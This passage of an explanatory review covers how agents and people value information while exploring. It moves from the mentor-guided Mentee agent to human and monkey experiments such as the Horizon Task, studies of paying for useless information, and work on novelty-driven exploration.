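Mentee was tested on a 10 × 10 grid with hidden traps. Once an agent fell into a trap, it received a reward of −30 on every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee did better than its mentor and three other agents: Inq, Thompson sampling and another agent that explores for information. It deferred to the mentor in about 7% of steps. The three other agents explored until they fell into traps.

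Mentee's exploration is only as safe as its mentor, and the mentor in this test knew every trap. Cohen and colleagues also don't guarantee that Mentee is safe when it acts on its own, because it may generalise badly and encounter a danger that the mentor never showed it. The theorem compares Mentee with the mentor from Mentee's present position, so an agent already in a trap would satisfy it if the mentor could do no better from there.

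## What people and animals do

An agent that seeks only reward and an agent that also seeks knowledge often make the same choices. With ten pulls left, both would try the unknown arm. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to change how useful the information is without changing the amount. Psychologists have done this by varying how many choices people have left and by offering information that nobody can use.

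### The Horizon Task

Ordinary bandit experiments confound reward and information. People mostly choose the arm that looks better, so the arm they know least about is usually the one that looks worse. Someone who picks it may want information or have made a mistake. In *Humans use directed and random exploration to solve the explore-exploit dilemma* (2014), Wilson, Geana and colleagues avoided this problem by controlling what people knew before their first free choice.

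Each participant played 320 short games with two slot machines. Each machine's payouts varied around its own average with a standard deviation of 8 points. For the first four turns, the computer chose which machine to play. In some games it assigned two turns to each machine, and in others three to one and one to the other. The player then had either one free choice or six, and knew which from the start. Wilson and colleagues analysed only the first free choice, because after that the players' own choices determined what they saw.

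A player who wants only reward would value information only in the long games, while a player with a constant information weight would favour the less familiar machine equally in long and short games. In the long games, people were equally likely to choose either machine when the less familiar one's payouts had averaged about 8 points less, so they acted as if its information were worth about 8 points. This bonus was larger in long games than in short ones for 25 of 30 participants. In long games, 28 of the 30 also followed the observed averages less closely.

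The change in the bonus is good evidence that people value information partly for its later use, and an information weight fixed at 1 can't explain it. But people also departed from the Bayes-optimal policy, because their bonus was larger than the best one for the task and their choices were partly random.

People who prefer the unfamiliar machine when only one choice remains may like information itself, or they may expect a better outcome from that machine. *Strategies for exploration in the domain of losses* found that people leaned towards the more uncertain option when the outcomes were losses. The best explanation was a prior that was optimistic about losses and pessimistic about gains.

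The effect of the horizon can also be interpreted in more than one way. In *Individual differences in strategic exploration may reflect rational consideration of learning*, Nussenbaum and Daw (2024) gave 163 adults a version of the task in which they picked apples from two trees. In half of the blocks, participants also saw the apple they would have got from the other tree. Their choice then had no effect on the information they received, so the number of remaining choices should not have mattered. But they still chose the less familiar tree more often in long games than in short ones.

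Nussenbaum and Daw suggest that people learn less from outcomes they only see than from outcomes they choose. On average, participants gave the apple they hadn't picked about 77% as much weight as the one they had. Those who learned best from the unpicked apples also changed their exploration most when those apples were shown. If people take this difference in learning into account, picking the unfamiliar tree was still useful to them, because they would learn more from its apple by picking it. They may instead have picked it because they followed a simple rule, such as exploring whenever many turns remain, or because they were more willing to gamble in long games.

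### Directed and random exploration

*Directed exploration* means favouring an option because one knows less about it. *Random exploration* means choosing less consistently when one is uncertain, which sometimes leads to the unfamiliar option by chance. Upper confidence bounds produce the first and Thompson sampling the second. The psychologist Samuel Gershman combined them in one formula:

probability of choosing option 1 = Φ(*w*₁*V* + *w*₂*RU* + *w*₃*V*/*TU*)

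*V* is the difference between the two options' estimated rewards. If σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the person's beliefs about those rewards, relative uncertainty *RU* is σ₁ − σ₂ and total uncertainty *TU* is √(σ₁² + σ₂²). Φ turns the score into a probability, and a score of zero gives 50%. *Dissociable neural correlates of uncertainty underlie different exploration strategies* explains that the formula reduces to upper confidence bounds when *w*₃ is zero and to Thompson sampling when *w*₂ is zero. A positive *w*₂ shifts choices towards the less certain option, and a positive *w*₃ makes people less sensitive to *V* when *TU* is high.

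Experimenters test this formula with pairs in which both arms can be uncertain. The safe and unknown arms would be a poor test because the safe arm has no uncertainty, so relative and total uncertainty would always rise and fall together.

In 2018, Gershman found that the combined formula described people's choices better than either method alone. One of his data sets, later reused in *Harnessing the flexibility of neural networks to predict dynamic theoretical parameters*, covers 44 people. In *Trait somatic anxiety is associated with reduced directed exploration*, Fan, Gershman and Phelps (2023) tested the formula on 985 people in two experiments. They labelled each arm as stable or fluctuating, and the average reward of a fluctuating arm drifted from turn to turn. All three of the formula's weights were positive, and in the first experiment the full formula performed better than every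 simpler version.

The directed part of exploration was small. The fitted curves from the first experiment imply that, when two arms looked equally good, people chose the left arm 50.6% of the time if only that arm fluctuated and 48.2% if only the right arm did. The evidence for random exploration is less clear than Fan and colleagues suggest. They report a steeper choice curve for two fluctuating arms than for two stable ones, but a steeper curve normally means that choices are less random.

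Directed and random exploration seem to depend on partly different processes. *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex* found that magnetic stimulation of an area at the front of the brain affected directed exploration but not random exploration. None of this shows that people want information for itself, since an uncertainty bonus is also a substitute for planning ahead and takes less computation.

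### Information that nobody can use

A more direct test is to offer information that can't affect any later decision. In *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards*, Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka (2009) trained two macaques to choose between two coloured targets by looking at them. One target brought up a symbol that showed how large the coming drink of water would be, and the other brought up a meaningless symbol. A few seconds after the choice, the monkey got either a large or a small drink, with equal probability whichever target it had chosen.

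One monkey chose the informative target about 80% of the time, and the other chose it almost always. Knowing the size of the water reward may have helped them prepare to drink. In a second version, both targets led to an informative symbol well before the water, but one led to it sooner. The monkeys preferred the earlier information, and they switched their choices when the experimenters swapped the colours.

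Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka also recorded 47 neurons, probably dopamine neurons, that respond when an animal can expect more water than before. The same neurons became more active when the informative target appeared. In the monkey whose preference varied from day to day, these neurons responded more strongly on days when the preference was stronger. The brain therefore seems to process the prospect of information much as it processes the prospect of water.

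Even so, a bonus for information gain doesn't straightforwardly predict the monkeys' choices. Without the informative symbol, a monkey still gets the same one bit from the drink itself a few seconds later. A monkey that wanted this information but didn't care when it came would have no preference for the symbol, so the monkeys must also have cared about timing.

The monkeys may have disliked being uncertain, or they may have wanted good news. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka note that the symbol for a large drink might please a monkey more than the symbol for a small one disappoints it. *The modulation of savouring by prediction error and its effects on choice* attributes the preference to the pleasure of looking forward to a reward, which depends on how the news compares with what the animal expected. On these accounts, the monkey doesn't value knowledge for its own sake.

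People will pay for useless information. *Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty* (Bennett, Bode and colleagues, 2016) reports two experiments with 40 people each. In every round, a lottery paid 20 cents or nothing with equal probability. While waiting for the result, participants watched five cards turn over one at a time. They could choose between cards whose majority colour revealed the result and cards that revealed nothing. The informative cards cost 0, 1, 3 or 5 cents, which the experimenters deducted only if the participant won.

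In the first experiment, participants chose the informative cards in 44% of rounds and gave up 2.9% of their available winnings to see them. Bennett and colleagues compared a model in which people value information only for its use with one in which every moment of uncertainty is unpleasant. The uncertainty model fitted 37 of the 40 participants better, but the other model was easy to beat because it predicts that nobody will consistently pay to see the cards. The comparison shows that people value early information but doesn't establish why, since the main models didn't include one based on the pleasure of anticipation.

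Disliking uncertainty differs from receiving a bonus for information gain, much as valuing accuracy differs from valuing learning. In the second experiment, people bought information slightly less often when the cards turned over more slowly, as expected if they disliked prolonged uncertainty. *The neural encoding of information prediction errors during non-instrumental information seeking* repeated the basic result with 22 people, who chose the information in 39% of rounds. Individual rates ranged from 15% to 100%, so no single weight describes everyone.

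People will even accept pain to learn a result early. In *When knowledge hurts*, participants could learn the result of a predetermined coin-flip lottery immediately in exchange for a painful stimulus. They accepted even strong pain in nearly half of the trials. They were also keener to know when the expected reward was higher or when the two possible rewards were further apart. A bonus that depends only on information gain can't explain the effect of the rewards, because changing their size doesn't change the information gain.

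### Avoiding bad news

*Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty* cites work showing that people and animals sometimes avoid resolving uncertainty when the answer may be bad. People may also avoid an answer that would make it harder to overcome conflicting motives.

Expected information gain is never negative, so an agent that gives it positive weight and has nothing else to consider would always seek information. A negative weight doesn't help, because the agent would then avoid good news as well as bad.

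Suppose a woman can find out now or in a month whether she has an untreatable illness, and the chances are even. Let the quality of her month be 1 if she knows she is healthy, 0 if she knows she is ill, and 0.7 if she doesn't know and can still hope. Finding out now would give her an average of 0.5, so she would rather wait. If uncertainty made the month miserable, with a quality of 0.3, she would rather find out now. The information gain from finding out is 0.693 nats in both cases.

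She could value knowledge and still avoid the answer. If she also valued information at 0.2 per nat, the answer would be worth an extra 0.14, which is less than the 0.2 she expects to lose. But a model of her choices needs a term for how her beliefs feel to her, and with that term it can predict that she seeks information in one situation and avoids it in another. Such a model can fit almost any behaviour unless researchers measure those feelings separately.

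### Novelty, surprise or information gain

If people have a drive to explore, it need not be for information gain. In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) built a maze in which the likely candidate drives lead to different behaviour. Participants moved between images by clicking one of three discs. A sequence of six images led to a goal, and wrong turns led to traps. From the fourth image, one disc led into a region of 50 images with mostly random connections, a version of the noisy television.

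Participants had to reach a goal five times. They knew there were three goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, but the maze was arranged so that everyone would in practice find only one. The value of that goal differed between participants. Those who found the 2-franc goal therefore had a reason to keep searching, while those who found the 4-franc goal had none.

Of the 57 people analysed, those with the 2-franc goal searched longest, and their searching did not decrease in later rounds. Some of those with the 4-franc goal also kept visiting the random region, although no better prize existed. Afterwards, 30 of the 57 could draw the whole path from the traps to the last image before the goal, so the searching wasn't simply a result of being lost.

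Modirshanechi and colleagues fitted four learning models that differed only in what drove exploration. The first used *novelty*, meaning how rarely an image had appeared. (Active inference uses the same word for parameter information gain.) The second used surprise, the third used information gain about the maze's connections, and the fourth had no such drive. The novelty model best predicted the choices of people it hadn't been fitted to, and the information gain model came second. By the fifth round, the novelty model predicted over 60% of individual actions, compared with 33% for guessing. An earlier study from the same group, which used a maze without randomness, also supported novelty as the drive.

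The result counts against exact information gain as a description of people, but not decisively. The models had about 30 parameters, and Modirshanechi and colleagues present them as summaries of the data that may not reflect how people think. An agent seeking information gain would also have had 100 sets of probabilities to learn in the random region, from two random actions at each of 50 images, unless it realised that they were all alike. The 2-franc group's long search was reasonable because they knew that better goals existed, so the 4-franc group's behaviour is better evidence of a drive that doesn't serve reward.

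The study that cites work on avoiding bad news reached a different result in a task where knowledge was the goal. Its 194 participants explored four tables, each with two decks of blue and orange cards, and tried to learn which deck on each table had more of each colour. They earned nothing while exploring and 25 cents for each correct answer in a later test. They tended to return to tables they had already sampled more, because those were harder to learn. If they had sought novelty, they would have favoured the tables from which they had drawn the fewest cards.

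Participants' current uncertainty about a table predicted their choices better than how much they could expect to learn from its next card. The two differ most when a table's decks are nearly identical, because one more card then reveals very little. Current uncertainty is easier to work out, because it doesn't require imagining the next card.

Participants also reversed their preference when they knew very little about either table. When their combined uncertainty about the two exceeded 1.28 nats (the maximum was 1.39), as it did in about a fifth of the trials, they chose the table they knew better. These choices were faster and didn't impair learning, so people may have been saving mental effort. The two studies suggest that people seek novelty when searching for prizes and uncertainty when searching for answers.

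### Fitting expected free energy to people

Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *The neural correlates of novelty and variability in human decision-making*, fitted expected free energy directly to the choices of 25 people while recording their brain activity with scalp electrodes. The task resembles the one Schwartenbeck and colleagues simulated. In each of 120 trials, participants chose between a safe path worth 6 apples and a risky path worth between 0 and 12. The risky path's condition, good or bad, changed at random between trials. In some trials, participants could first give a forest ranger one apple to learn the condition.

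The active inference model had separate weights for extrinsic value, state information gain and parameter information gain. It fitted the choices better than two reinforcement learning models, even after a penalty for its extra parameters. Zhang and colleagues take this as support for active inference and highlight that people usually chose to ask the ranger.

But asking was also the best way to collect apples. The risky path gave 9.6 apples on average in the good condition and 2.4 in the bad one. Without asking, a person would average 6 apples on either path. A person who asked could take the risky path in the good condition and the other path in the bad one, which would average 7.8 apples, or 6.8 after subtracting the apple given up to ask. Someone who wanted only apples should therefore have asked every time once they knew these averages.

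The rival models were also too limited to isolate the effect of an information term. Neither had an information bonus; their parameters were a learning rate, a randomness setting and, in one model, a prior. A fairer test would include a reward-maximising planner that accounts for how it could use the ranger's answer, and a reinforcement learning model with an ordinary uncertainty bonus.

The brain recordings are inconclusive. Activity at the front of the brain correlated with expected free energy when participants decided whether to ask, and with the value of learning about the risky path when they chose between paths. But expected free energy includes extrinsic value, which also correlated with brain activity at both stages. Similar correlations would also appear if the brain calculated the reward value of information, because that often rises and falls with the value of learning.

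### What a fitted weight can show

An information weight estimated from behaviour may reflect how someone plans more than what they value. In more than 99 out of 100 ten-pull games of the two-armed problem, an agent that looks one pull ahead and counts each nat as one unit of reward would make the same choices as a perfect planner who wants only reward. A researcher who fitted the one-step model to the planner's choices would find an information weight of about 1, although the planner places no value on information for its own sake.

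In a game with a single pull, the planner would take the safe arm and the agent with the bonus would not. People are harder to classify, because someone who can't plan ten pulls ahead may use a bonus as a shortcut and drop it near the end. Patience also matters. *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration* links directed exploration to how heavily people discount later rewards. The experiments with useless information avoid most of these problems, but habits people formed where information is usually useful could persist in the laboratory.

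A designer couldn't determine how much an artificial agent should value knowledge by measuring how much people value it, even if the measurement were exact. People kept exploring a random region after finding the best prize, and they avoided the most uncertain tables, perhaps because thinking about them took effort. An agent with a better memory, a different deadline or a more accurate model would have no reason to copy either habit.
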